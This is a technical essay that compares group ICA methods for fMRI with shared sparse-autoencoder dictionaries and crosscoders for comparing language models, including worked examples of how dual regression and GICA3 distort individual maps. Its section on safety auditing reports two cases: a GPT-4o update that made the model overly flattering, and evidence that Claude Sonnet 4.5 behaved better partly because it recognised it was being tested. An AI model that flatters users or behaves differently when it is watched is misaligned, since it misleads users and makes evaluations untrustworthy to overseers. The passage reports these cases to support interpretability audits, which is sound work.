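# What group analysis of brain scans teaches about shared feature dictionaries for neural networks

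## One set of components for many brains or many networks

Since 2001, a common way to compare activity across many brains has been to extract one set of activity patterns from everyone's scans at once, then work out each person's own version of every pattern. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have recently adopted a similar method for language models. They train one dictionary of internal features on several models, or on several stages of one model, and compare how the models use it. Both methods factor a large table of numbers into two smaller ones, and in both, what all the brains or models share can hide or distort what is peculiar to one of them. Brain-imaging researchers have had about twenty years longer to find out when this happens.

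### What a brain scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) images the whole brain about once a second. Each image consists of voxels, small volumes of brain a few millimetres across. The scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The 2022 review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains that this signal changes as active cells use oxygen and fresh blood flows in, and that it trails the neural activity by a few seconds. Methods that decompose scans take the signal as given, although researchers still argue over how closely it follows metabolism. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reported that oxygen use moved the opposite way in about 40% of the voxels with significant BOLD changes, though noise in the oxygen estimates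 may account for much of that figure.

Brain scans produce a lot of data. The Human Connectome Project, an American study of young adults, recorded an image of 104 by 90 by 72 voxels every 0.72 seconds. Each person did four resting runs, in which they lay still and looked at a cross. Each run lasted about fourteen and a half minutes and yielded 1,200 images.

Analysts lay out the scan of subject $i$ as a matrix $Y_i$ with one row for each time point and one column for each voxel, the convention that Michael, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving subject variability in group fMRI analysis*, follow. A decomposition then approximates it by a product:

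$$Y_i \approx A_i S_i$$

Each component contributes one column to $A_i$ and one row to $S_i$. The column is its time course, which gives its strength at each moment of the scan. The row is its spatial map, which gives the weight of each voxel. Suppose a person watches a checkerboard that flickers on and off. One component might have large weights in the visual cortex and a time course that rises a few seconds after each onset. Another might have large weights around the edge of the brain and a time course that jumps whenever the head moves. Multiplying each time course by its map and adding the results roughly reproduces the scan.

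Infinitely many factorisations fit the same scan equally well, because $(A_i M)(M^{-1} S_i)$ equals $A_i S_i$ for any invertible matrix $M$. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses among them by assuming that the spatial maps are statistically independent, so that a voxel's weight in one map carries no information about its weight in another. Calhoun, Liu and Adalı (2008) point out in *A review of group ICA for fMRI data* that independence is stricter than a lack of correlation, which is all that the older principal component analysis provides. The usual justification for assuming independence goes back to McKeown and colleagues, who brought ICA to fMRI in 1998. As Svensén, Kruggel and Benali (2002) recount it in *ICA of fMRI Group Study Data*, the places where a task activates the brain should be unrelated to the places where head movement or scanner noise shows up.

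The sum of several independent signals has a histogram closer to a bell curve than the histograms of the signals themselves. The FSL Course's *Resting-State fMRI* (2026), teaching material for a widely used analysis package, explains that ICA therefore finds independent maps by searching for the combinations of the recorded images whose histograms look least like a bell curve, since random mixing would be unlikely to produce them. The method fails if the sources' own histograms are bell curves. A later section covers the exact conditions for a unique answer.

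### Language models in the same notation

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, the activations of its hidden units. Recording one layer while model $m$ reads a text gives a matrix $X_m$ with one row per token and one column per hidden unit. Tokens take the place of time points, and hidden units that of voxels.

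Individual hidden units are often hard to interpret. The leading explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, each concept as a direction in the space of activations, so that the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It learns a large dictionary of features, usually with many more entries than the layer has hidden units, and rewrites each token's activations as a sum of only a few of them:

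$$X_m \approx F_m D_m$$

Here $F_m$ holds the activation of every feature on every token, and $D_m$ holds one decoder vector per feature, the direction that the feature adds to the model's activations when it is active. In a widely used version, which Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, take as their building block, the reconstruction of a single token's activation vector $x$ is

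$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{lat}})\big)+b$$

The formula reads from the inside out. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and drops the rest. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, whose columns are the decoder vectors, then sums the directions of the remaining features, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset vectors $b$ and $b_{\text{lat}}$ until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.

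A crosscoder does this for several layers or models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed it as a preliminary research note at the AI company Anthropic. Their encoder adds up contributions from all the models to get a single set of feature activations for each token. Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from the common set:

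$$X_m \approx F D_m$$

The matrix $F$ no longer has an index because all the models share it. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this property to compare models feature by feature. A feature's decoder vector in a given model describes what the feature contributes there. If the vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature is exclusive to the first. These dictionaries are far larger than anything in fMRI. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained theirs with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

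### Why separate decompositions are hard to compare

Decomposing each brain or model separately makes the results hard to compare, partly because the components have to be matched afterward. In ICA, independence narrows down the matrix $M$ but doesn't fix the order, sign or scale of the components. For example, doubling a time course and halving its map leaves their product unchanged. One subject's seventh component may correspond to another's twenty-third, with its sign reversed. SAEs have less of this ambiguity, though the order of their features is also arbitrary. Their feature activations cannot be negative, which removes the arbitrary sign, and many training procedures, including that of Ognev and colleagues, fix the length of the decoder vectors, which removes the arbitrary scale.

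An analyst could fix all this by matching components across subjects if every subject had the same ones. But small changes in the data can lead ICA to split the signal differently, as the FSL Course slides note. Svensén and colleagues saw this in an experiment with five people who watched a checkerboard switch on and off. For one of them, a separate ICA produced two components where the analysis of the whole group produced one, and both the maps and the time courses suggested that the group component summarised the two. Neither result is plainly wrong, but a one-to-one match can pair the group component with only one of the two.

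The analyst also chooses the number of components, called the model order, which directly affects how signals are split. In the FSL Course's example, 15 components are too few to estimate the signals well, 33 is a suitable number, and 165 break single signals into fragments spread over several maps. The Human Connectome Project released its group decomposition at six sizes, from 15 to 300 components.

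SAEs show the same behaviour on a larger scale. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. With about 131,000 features and a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. This may be less alarming than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the useful signal, and that the unstable ones reflect small subspaces that recur across runs but are divided differently each time. Even so, comparing two lists of features raises much the same problem as the checkerboard, because an unmatched feature may represent something the other model lacks or something the other dictionary has divided differently.

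A common decomposition makes the individuals share one list from the start, so no matching is needed. Ognev and colleagues tested this on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. They gave each model its own encoder and decoder around a shared list of features, and compared the result with separate SAEs matched after training. Activations of the shared features correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of the matched features, and the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs. Some of this agreement comes from the training, which optimizes each model's feature activations to reconstruct the other models' activations too. But the advantage over matching held even when features were selected separately for each model, so it was not simply a result of joint selection.

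### What an auditor wants from the comparison

Brain researchers usually compare subjects to find differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people. Much of the interest in comparing language models comes from safety auditing. Programmers reviewing an update to a large piece of software use a tool called a diff, which shows them the lines that have changed, so they don't have to reread all the code. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks, and Lindsey and colleagues trace the proposal to a team at OpenAI in 2018. An auditor who already knows the old model would like to see only what is new in the updated one.

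Comparing models' internals is attractive because the auditor need not know in advance what to look for, whereas a behavioural test covers a risk that somebody has already thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model overly flattering. They suggest that a comparison of internals could have flagged the change before release, though nobody had run one. Their companion article, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), notes that one comparison can turn up thousands of features that only one model has, of which perhaps a small fraction matter for safety. At that time they had not tried their method, which compares unrelated models, on the most capable systems.

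Comparisons between stages of one model have already been used in a real audit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety documentation for a model released in 2025, tracks how SAE features respond, as training proceeds, to prompts that tempt the model to misbehave. A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" grew considerably more active on these prompts. When the researchers suppressed it in the finished model, misbehaviour became more common in their automated audits. They concluded that the model probably behaved better in tests partly because it recognised them as tests, which the test scores could not reveal. The feature's natural activity only weakly predicted behaviour from one prompt to the next, so the finding explains a small part of the variation.

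An audit of this kind needs a common dictionary. If each model had its own, many features that seemed new in the new model would merely have split, merged or failed to turn up in one training run. The auditor also has to know which differences between the models a common dictionary can represent, and that depends on which half of the factorisation the models share.

### Which half is shared

Group ICA comes in two main forms. An analyst can stack the subjects' matrices on top of each other, so that the second person's time points follow the first person's. This is temporal concatenation, and it yields one set of spatial maps for everybody, with a separate stretch of time course for each subject. Or the analyst can set the matrices side by side, so that the second person's voxels follow the first person's. Svensén and colleagues did this, and wrote their model as

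$$[Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_K] = A\,[S_1, S_2, \dots, S_K]$$

Here all $K$ subjects share the same time courses $A$, and each has their own maps. The equation has the same form as $X_m \approx F D_m$. A crosscoder shares feature activations, the counterpart of time courses, across models and gives each model its own decoder vectors, the counterpart of maps. If researchers instead apply one ordinary SAE to several models or layers, the decoder vectors are shared and each model or layer has its own activations, as in temporal concatenation. Lindsey and colleagues contrast crosscoders with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model. In that earlier work, a feature counts as the same across layers if its direction is the same, whereas in a crosscoder it counts as the same if it is active on the same pieces of text.

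| Method | Common to all | Each individual's own | What has to line up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ICA, pooled along time | Spatial maps | Time courses | Brain anatomy |
| Group ICA, pooled along space | Time courses | Spatial maps | Timing of the task |
| One SAE applied to several models or layers | Decoder vectors | Feature activations | Activation spaces |
| Crosscoder | Feature activations | Decoder vectors | Text |
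| SharedSAE, in joint training | Which features are active on a token | Strength of activation, decoder vectors | Text |

This table pairs brain methods with language-model methods. We inferred the pairing from the equations, and no published work seems to have made it.

The last column helps explain why the two fields usually pool along different dimensions. Pooling along time requires each voxel to mark the same place in every brain, so analysts first warp all the scans to a standard anatomy. Pooling along space needs no such warping, as Svensén and colleagues note, but it requires everyone to go through the same events at the same moments, which people lying at rest do not. Calhoun and colleagues add that fMRI signals vary much more in time than in space, which is probably why pooling along time works better and became the norm. The situation is reversed for language models, because two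 unrelated models have no common anatomy and may not even have the same number of hidden units, but anyone can feed them the same text.

The shared half also limits which differences a comparison can show. If a fine-tuned model keeps a concept but represents it in a new direction, a single SAE with fixed decoder vectors will capture it badly, whereas a crosscoder can use a separate decoder vector for each model. Lindsey and colleagues found such shifts within a model, where the directions of most features drift substantially from layer to layer. If the fine-tuned model keeps the direction but uses the concept on different text, the single SAE shows the change as a feature that is active in one model and inactive in the other. A crosscoder can't show the change this way because it uses one set of activations for both models.

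The fMRI work suggests what may happen to differences of this second sort. Svensén and colleagues expected common time courses to suppress weak sources whose timing varied between subjects, and they saw regions with slightly different timing merge into a single component. Yet their method also found some components that belonged to only one subject, which is what crosscoder users hope for. Two stricter designs listed by Calhoun and colleagues allow even less variation between subjects. Averaging the scans before the analysis assumes that everyone has the same maps and time courses, and tensor ICA lets subjects differ only in the strength of each component, given by a single number.

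A crosscoder and group ICA pooled along time both share the half that carries their statistical assumption, although the table puts them in opposite categories. The shape of the data determines which half that is, because a search for independence or sparsity needs many samples and finds them along the longer side of the matrix. A resting run in the Human Connectome Project has 1,200 rows and several hundred thousand columns, so ICA of fMRI places its assumption on the spatial maps. A crosscoder's training data has perhaps 100 million rows and a few thousand columns, so an SAE or crosscoder places its assumption on the feature activations. The table is the right guide to which individual differences a method has room for. Where the assumption falls matters more for whether the components are uniquely determined, and on that point a crosscoder resembles ordinary group ICA more than it resembles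 the method of Svensén and colleagues.

Three questions apply to any of these methods, whether the individuals are brains or models. The first is what happens to individual variability. If one individual differs from the others in the half of the decomposition that all of them share, the difference may survive, average out, or show up as an apparent difference in the other half. The second is identifiability, which is whether the data and assumptions determine the components, apart from their order and scale, or whether a second run could return a different set that fits as well. The third is back-reconstruction, the step from the group result to each individual's own maps and time courses. A crosscoder learns each model's decoder vectors during training, so little is left to reconstruct. Group ICA pooled along time returns maps for the group, and the analyst still has to estimate each subject's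 maps from that subject's scan.

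## Group ICA and the ways back to the individual subject

Vince Calhoun and three colleagues published the standard form of group ICA in 2001. They took scans from nine people who had watched a visual stimulus alternate between left and right, and joined them end to end in time. According to a later review by Calhoun and colleagues, the left and right visual cortex formed two components, each following its own stimulus. Some visual association areas formed another component, whose time course didn't follow the task. There are now several alternatives to the 2001 paper's back-reconstruction step, and the different versions can produce different maps for the same person.

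### From many scans to one set of maps

In principle, an analyst could stack everyone's scans and run ICA on the stack, but the matrix would be very large. A thousand people with four Human Connectome Project runs each would produce 4.8 million rows. Analysts first shrink the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few uncorrelated patterns that capture the most variance and drops the rest.

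The usual pipeline applies PCA twice. *Longitudinal brain connectivity changes associated with successful smoking cessation*, a December 2025 study, is a typical example. It reduced each scan to 64 components, stacked the results, reduced the stack to 20 components, and ran ICA on those.

In symbols, let $T$ be the number of images in subject $i$'s scan $Y_i$. The first PCA supplies a matrix $P_i$ with $L$ rows and $T$ columns, and the product $P_iY_i$ is the reduced scan. Each of its $L$ rows is a weighted sum of the original images. The analyst stacks the reduced scans of all $K$ subjects, and a second PCA supplies a matrix $H$ that brings the stack down to $C$ rows, where $C$ is the model order. If $H_i$ is the block of $H$ that multiplies subject $i$'s part of the stack, the result is

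$$X = H_1P_1Y_1 + H_2P_2Y_2 + \dots + H_KP_KY_K$$

ICA then factors this small matrix as $X = BS$. The $C$ rows of $S$ are the group's spatial maps, and $B$ is a square mixing matrix. (Calhoun and colleagues write $F_i^{-1}$ for $P_i$, $G^{-1}$ for $H$ and $A$ for $B$.) No subject has an individual map yet. $B$ doesn't contain ordinary time courses, because both reductions have mixed the time points together.

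### Three routes back

The 2001 method, which later papers call GICA1, undoes the reductions in reverse order. Let $G_i$ be the block of the pseudo-inverse of $H$ that belongs to subject $i$. (A pseudo-inverse, which a superscript plus sign marks below, does the work of an inverse for matrices that aren't square, and gives the least-squares solution.) Undoing the group reduction gives $P_iY_i \approx G_iBS$. GICA1 lets the subject have maps $S_i$ in place of $S$ and solves for them:

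$$S_i = (G_iB)^{+}P_iY_i, \qquad A_i = P_i^{+}G_iB$$

The columns of $A_i$ are the subject's time courses, back at their full length of $T$ images.

GICA3 came later. Erhardt, Rachakonda and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of multi-subject ICA methods for analysis of fMRI data*, introduced it in a conference abstract, which they expanded into a journal article in 2011. They wanted two properties. A subject's time courses multiplied by the subject's maps should reproduce the scan, up to whatever PCA has discarded, and the maps of all the subjects should add up to the group map. These formulas have both:

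$$S_i = B^{-1}H_iP_iY_i, \qquad A_i = P_i^{+}H_i^{+}B$$

The second property holds because adding the $S_i$ over all subjects gives $B^{-1}X$, which is $S$. Each subject's map is therefore that subject's contribution to the group map.

Dual regression takes a different route and ignores the reducing matrices altogether. Christian Beckmann and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2009. It needs only the group maps and the subject's original scan, as the formulas in Michael and colleagues make clear:

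$$A_i = Y_iS^{+}, \qquad S_i = A_i^{+}Y_i$$

Stage one regresses every image of the scan on the group maps, which yields a strength for each map at each moment, and so a set of time courses. Stage two regresses every voxel's signal on those time courses, which yields a weight for each voxel, and so a set of maps. Both are multiple regressions, with all the components in the model at once, so each time course is an average over the voxels of its map after allowing for the other maps. The group maps can come from anywhere, including an atlas or a different set of people. (Because a crosscoder shares its activations, an analogous procedure for a new model would need only the second regression.)

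Erhardt and colleagues report that GICA1 approximates dual regression and equals it when there is no PCA reduction. The algebra confirms this and shows that only the first reduction matters for the equality. If $P_i$ neither discards nor rescales anything, the group PCA guarantees that $P_i^{+}G_iB = Y_iS^{+}$. GICA1's time courses are then the same as those from stage one of dual regression, and its maps are the same as those from stage two. Criticisms of dual regression's logic therefore also apply to GICA1.

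### What the first reduction can remove

Beckmann and colleagues object to back-projection, their term for methods like GICA1, because of $P_i$. In both GICA1 and GICA3, a subject's maps equal some matrix times $P_iY_i$. Each map is therefore a weighted sum of the $L$ rows that the first PCA kept, so it cannot contain anything the PCA discarded.

This can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a network is equally strong in patients and in healthy people, but the patients move more in the scanner and breathe less regularly. PCA keeps the patterns with the most variance. It keeps the network in the healthy group but drops it in many patients, because their movement and breathing produce patterns with more variance. The patients' back-projected maps of the network are then built from patterns that don't contain it, and a statistical test will show a difference in a network that hasn't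 changed. Dual regression goes back to the full scans, so it avoids this problem as long as the group maps include the network.

That condition isn't guaranteed, because the group maps usually come from the same pipeline. In *Group-PCA for very large fMRI datasets*, Smith, Hyvärinen, Beckmann and colleagues (2014) call the first reduction "variance-greedy" because it can't distinguish a strong artefact found in only one subject from a weaker signal that all subjects share. They add that analysts typically keep only as many components per subject as they want for the group, so a signal too faint to find in one person may be lost even though combining data from a thousand people would have revealed it.

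Their remedy is to avoid reducing each subject's data separately. One of their two algorithms, MIGP, stacks two or three scans and keeps the top $m$ components, each weighted by its strength. Typically, $m$ is larger than the number of images in one scan. MIGP then appends the next person's scan, runs PCA again, keeps the top $m$ components, and repeats this through the whole sample. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of people. On Human Connectome Project data, the result agreed to better than 99.99% with a full calculation that had required a machine with 1.25 terabytes of memory.

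How much the objection matters in practice depends on $L$. The smoking study kept 64 components per scan to estimate 20, which is much safer than keeping only 20. Nickerson, Smith and colleagues defend dual regression in *Using Dual Regression to Investigate Network Shape and Amplitude in Functional Connectivity* (2017), but they accept that the two approaches are generally equivalent when the first PCA only rescales the data and discards nothing.

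### A shifted map in four voxels

Erhardt and colleagues object that the two stages of dual regression make contradictory assumptions. Stage one assumes that the subject's maps are the group maps, but stage two then estimates maps that differ from them. The researchers warn that one component's pattern may appear in another component's map.

A brain with four voxels is enough to show this. Let the group maps be $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. One subject's first network matches the group's, but the second is one voxel to the left, at $(0,1,1,0)$. Their time courses, $a$ and $b$, are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Without noise, the signals in the four voxels are $a$, $a+b$, $b$ and $0$.

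In stage one, the group maps don't overlap, so each time course is just the average over the two voxels of its map:

$$t_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a + (a+b)\big) = a + \tfrac{b}{2}, \qquad t_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + 0) = \tfrac{b}{2}$$

The true time courses were uncorrelated, but the estimated ones have a covariance of 0.25 and variances of 1.25 and 0.25, so they correlate at $0.25/\sqrt{1.25 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.45. An analyst who interprets correlation between time courses as communication between networks would conclude that the two networks are coupled in this person.

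Stage two expresses each voxel's signal in terms of $t_1$ and $t_2$. Since $b = 2t_2$ and $a = t_1 - t_2$, the four voxels' signals are $t_1 - t_2$, $t_1 + t_2$, $2t_2$ and $0$. The coefficients of $t_1$ give the first map as $(1,1,0,0)$, which is correct. The coefficients of $t_2$ give the second map as $(-1,1,2,0)$, which should have been $(0,1,1,0)$. The first voxel is not part of the second network but gets a weight of $-1$ in its map.

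Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because the wrong time courses times the wrong maps reproduce the scan exactly. Any factorisation has this ambiguity, since an invertible matrix $M$ can be chosen freely. ICA fixed one $M$ for the group, and it is wrong for this subject. In this example, repeating the two regressions with the subject's new maps in place of the group's returns the same time courses and maps. Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that spatial variability degrades dual regression and suggest that an iterated version by Kim and colleagues may be necessary. That version adds a preference for sparse maps, which can lead to a different $M$.

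The same calculation works for any number of voxels. Write the subject's true maps as the group maps plus a deviation, $S + D_i$, and the true time courses as $A_i$. Without noise, stage one returns

$$Y_iS^{+} = A_i(I + D_iS^{+})$$

The error is $D_iS^{+}$, the part of the deviation that resembles the group maps. Teaching slides from FMRIB (2022), Oxford's centre for functional MRI, reproduce a draft paper by Beckmann, Woolrich and Smith that models a subject's maps as the group maps plus Gaussian noise, independent from voxel to voxel. Under that model there is no contradiction, because independent noise over hundreds of thousands of voxels bears almost no resemblance to any map, so $D_iS^{+}$ is close to zero and stage one is nearly right. The error can be large when a network has moved. In the example, the deviation is $(0,1,0,-1)$, and it moves half of $b$ out of the second time course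 and into the first. How serious the supposed contradiction is therefore depends on whether people differ from the group by independent noise or by shifts in position, and brain regions do differ in position and size from one person to the next.

GICA3 doesn't escape the problem, though it puts the error elsewhere. When the first PCA neither discards nor rescales anything, the maps from the two methods differ in a single factor. With $A_i$ now standing for the time courses from stage one, they are

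$$S_i^{\text{dual}} = (A_i^{\top}A_i)^{-1}A_i^{\top}Y_i, \qquad S_i^{\text{GICA3}} = \Big(\sum_j A_j^{\top}A_j\Big)^{-1}A_i^{\top}Y_i$$

The factor in parentheses corrects for overlap between time courses. Dual regression uses the overlap it finds in this one subject, which may be false. GICA3 uses the overlap summed over everyone. Suppose the four-voxel subject belongs to a large group whose other members all have the group maps, with uncorrelated time courses of unit variance. Multiplying GICA3's maps by the number of subjects, and dividing its time courses by the same number, puts the results on a common scale:

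| | First time course | First map | Second time course | Second map | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $a$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | $b$ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Dual regression | $a + b/2$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | $b/2$ | (−1, 1, 2, 0) | 0.45 |
| GICA3 | $a$ | (1, 1.5, 0.5, 0) | $2b - a$ | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.45 |

GICA3 finds the shifted map at half its size and without the negative weight, but its first map spreads into the third voxel and it introduces a false coupling of the opposite sign. Each method gets one map and one time course right, apart from scale, but the two belong to different components.

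### The comparison by Erhardt and colleagues

Erhardt and colleagues tested the methods on real scans and on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The simulation had 32 subjects and eight components. They tried every combination of four ways back to the subject (GICA1, an intermediate GICA2, GICA3 and dual regression) and three ways of doing the first reduction, and varied the number of components kept after it from 60 down to 4. A standard criterion for model order gave six components, two fewer than the true number.

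GICA3, combined with a separate PCA for each subject, had the lowest error for both maps and time courses. More generally, GICA3 was consistently good at maps, while GICA1 and dual regression were consistently good at time courses. The paper recommends GICA3, describing its maps as much better and its time courses as comparable.

They also compared GICA3 and dual regression on one task-related component in two people, the one for whom the methods agreed most and the one for whom the methods agreed least. The predicted mixing of components appeared in both of dual regression's maps. Even for the person with the most agreement, dual regression's map contained a trace of a second component, while GICA3's was clean. For the person with the least, dual regression's map was weaker in the correct region and contained a trace of a different component, whose time course made an abrupt step.

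The real scans came from 28 healthy people who listened for a rare sound in a series of regular ones. The comparison focused on the default mode network, a set of regions typically more active at rest than during a task. In the person for whom the methods agreed most, dual regression gave negative weights in places where GICA3 gave none. These negative weights look a lot like the $-1$ in the four-voxel example, but nobody knows this person's true map, so the scans can't show which method is right.

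The recommendation has affected practice. GIFT's *New Features*, the release notes for the software that grew out of Calhoun's work, calls GICA3 the recommended method, and the smoking study used it. Dual regression is the standard route in the rival Oxford package, FSL. Both groups were therefore testing methods they also distribute.

Nickerson and colleagues, two of whom had helped to introduce dual regression, replied that the choice between the methods is "not one of empirical validation". They argue that back-projection is a heuristic whose results depend strongly on the first reduction, and that it can be tuned to do well in a particular simulation. Dual regression, they say, is safer when conditions are unknown because it rests on a statistical model of how the data arise. They are right that a simulation with eight components can't show what happens in every scanner. But Erhardt and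 colleagues varied the reduction widely, and GICA3 still produced good maps. A statistical model also protects the analyst only to the extent that it is true. The Gaussian model covers scatter around the group map, but such scatter would rarely produce the kind of artefacts that Erhardt and colleagues describe. Their evidence favours GICA3 for maps. Beckmann's argument still applies to a network too weak to survive the first PCA, and no choice of formula after that step can answer it.

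Another option is to estimate the group and subject maps together. *PathFinder* (2026) describes a joint decomposition in which every subject's data constrain the group maps and each subject also has their own maps. Its results closely matched those of dual regression. This agreement is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't show whether either method is accurate for someone whose networks are in different places from the group's.

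### Shape and amplitude

A network can differ between people in its shape, which is the pattern of voxels that take part, and in its amplitude, which is how strongly those voxels fluctuate. Amplitude carries information of its own. Nickerson and colleagues cite studies in which the visual cortex fluctuated less when people lay looking at a fixed point than when they closed their eyes.

In dual regression, differences in network amplitude between people appear in either the time courses or the spatial maps, depending on whether the analyst divides each stage-one time course by its standard deviation before stage two. Suppose a network of two voxels has group map $(1,1)$ and a common time course $c$ of unit variance. If the whole network is 10% stronger in one person, stage one returns $1.1c$. Without normalisation, stage two regresses each voxel on $1.1c$ and returns $(1,1)$, so the map doesn't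 show the difference. Normalising first rescales the time course to $c$, and stage two then returns $(1.1,1.1)$.

A change in only part of the network causes more trouble. If only the second voxel fluctuates 50% more strongly, stage one averages $c$ and $1.5c$ to get $1.25c$. Without normalisation, the map is $(0.8,1.2)$, so the first voxel seems to have weakened although it hasn't changed. Normalisation gives the correct map, $(1,1.5)$.

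Nickerson and colleagues found the same pattern in a realistic simulation. They built data for 36 subjects from eight published network maps and time courses taken from real scans, then altered the data for half of the subjects in three ways. They made a visual network 10% stronger throughout, made one region of the default mode network 50% stronger, and moved some deep brain regions from one network to another. Dual regression without normalisation missed the first change and showed the second as increases and decreases across the whole network. With normalisation, it located both changes correctly. Both versions detected the third change, which altered the shape of the networks.

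They conclude that normalisation is necessary. FSL's current documentation, *Dual regression*, also recommends it, but more mildly, describing a choice between testing for shape alone and testing for shape and amplitude together. The simulation is a reason to distrust the first option. A map without normalisation measures only shape if no part of the network has changed in strength, and the analyst seldom knows whether that is true. The drawback of normalisation is that it mixes shape and amplitude in one number, which varies more between people, so a study may need more participants.

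The simulation also made the task easier for dual regression. Stage one used the maps that had generated the data, which a real analysis would have to estimate. Apart from the deliberate changes, every subject's networks were in the same place. The simulation therefore tests whether dual regression handles amplitude, but it hardly addresses Erhardt and colleagues' complaint. Normalisation doesn't help with that complaint. In the four-voxel example, it shrinks the second map from $(-1,1,2,0)$ to $(-0.5,0.5,1,0)$ and leaves the negative weight in place.

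FSL users sometimes find a significant difference between patients and controls in voxels outside the network they are testing. The FSL documentation says this isn't necessarily a problem as long as the voxels lie in grey matter, since the region may, for example, have a weak positive correlation with the network in one group and a weak negative one in the other. That may well be right, but the first voxel in the example also lies outside the second network, and its negative weight came entirely from a map that had moved by one voxel. If a disease shifts or reshapes a network, the same calculation would produce a difference in places the disease didn't affect.

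Head movement can also look like a change of amplitude, because a jolt causes a large spike in the time courses. Nickerson and colleagues took scans of 39 people, some healthy and some with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, and split them by how much they had moved, with each diagnosis about equally represented in both groups. The two groups still differed across much of a network involved in executive control. Schizophrenia patients and healthy people differed in overlapping regions, but these differences vanished when the researchers excluded everyone who had moved more than 1.5 millimetres. The smaller sample could explain some of that, although lowering the statistical threshold didn't bring the differences back. In a visual network, the same exclusion revealed a difference between patients and controls that movement had hidden. The researchers recommend inspecting the time courses from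 stage one before trusting any map. In one healthy person, those time courses showed a head rotation of less than 0.006 radians, about a third of a degree, which the usual measure of displacement had missed.

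## Simulated subjects who differ: group ICA against independent vector analysis

Dual regression and GICA3 both adjust the group's maps to fit one person's scan. Neither checks whether the adjusted maps are independent of each other, even though group ICA chose the group's maps for their independence. In the four-voxel example, that check would have exposed the error. The person's true maps, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, are exactly independent, because a voxel's weight in one doesn't help predict its weight in the other. The two estimated maps have a correlation of −0.45 under dual regression and 0.45 under GICA3.

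Two other methods build this requirement into the estimate for each person. Independent vector analysis (IVA) decomposes everyone's scans at the same time without pooling them. Group-information-guided ICA (GIG-ICA) uses the group's maps to guide a new decomposition of each scan. Researchers have tested both on simulated subjects, whose true networks they know.

### Decomposing every scan at once

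Michael and colleagues trace IVA to the problem of separating signals that reach a sensor mixed and delayed. The original method decomposed each frequency band of a recording and linked the results across bands, so that a source kept the same place in the order of components in every band. In 2008, Lee and colleagues applied it to fMRI, with people in place of frequency bands.

As in group ICA, PCA first reduces subject $i$'s scan to a matrix $X_i$ with $C$ rows. IVA doesn't stack these matrices. It looks for a separate square matrix $W_i$ for each subject, which gives that subject's maps directly as $S_i = W_iX_i$. Let $s_n(v)$ be the list of $K$ weights that voxel $v$ has in component $n$, one from each subject's map. Vu, Laport and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Independent Vector Analysis with Reference for Multi-Subject fMRI Analysis*, write the quantity to minimise as

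$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\sum_{n}\log p_n\big(s_n(v)\big)-\sum_i\log|\det W_i|$$

where $V$ is the number of voxels and $p_n$ is a joint probability distribution for the $K$ weights. The sum over $n$ treats different components as independent. Within one component, $p_n$ allows the subjects' weights to depend on each other, so the fit improves when similar maps from different people occupy the same position. Nobody has to match the components afterward. The last term prevents the algorithm from improving the fit by shrinking every map to zero.

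If there are two subjects, $p_n$ is Gaussian, and each person's maps are uncorrelated with unit variance, IVA in effect minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n\log(1-r_n^2)$, where $r_n$ is the correlation between the two people's maps of component $n$. A pair of maps that correlate at 0.9 contributes −0.83, a pair that correlate at 0.5 contributes −0.14, and an unrelated pair contributes 0. Lining up similar networks therefore lowers the objective, but a network that only one person has incurs no penalty.

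The Gaussian version uses only correlations. A Laplace distribution, with its sharp peak and long tails, suits brain networks better but takes longer to fit. The usual compromise, IVA-GL, runs the Gaussian version first and starts the Laplace version from its answer. (The conditions under which IVA has a unique answer come up in a later section.)

With 25 simulated subjects and 25 components, Michael and colleagues found that IVA took more than 16 minutes and group ICA took less than one. Vu and colleagues write that IVA's performance declines as the number of subjects grows and when the subjects hardly differ. The Gaussian version needs a $K \times K$ covariance matrix for each component, where $K$ is the number of subjects. For 98 subjects, each matrix has 4,851 distinct entries.

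### Steering each decomposition with the group's maps

GIG-ICA, which Du and Fan published in 2013, begins with an ordinary group ICA. It then searches each person's scan for one map at a time. The search favors maps that resemble the corresponding group map and have a histogram far from a bell curve, the usual sign of an independent source.

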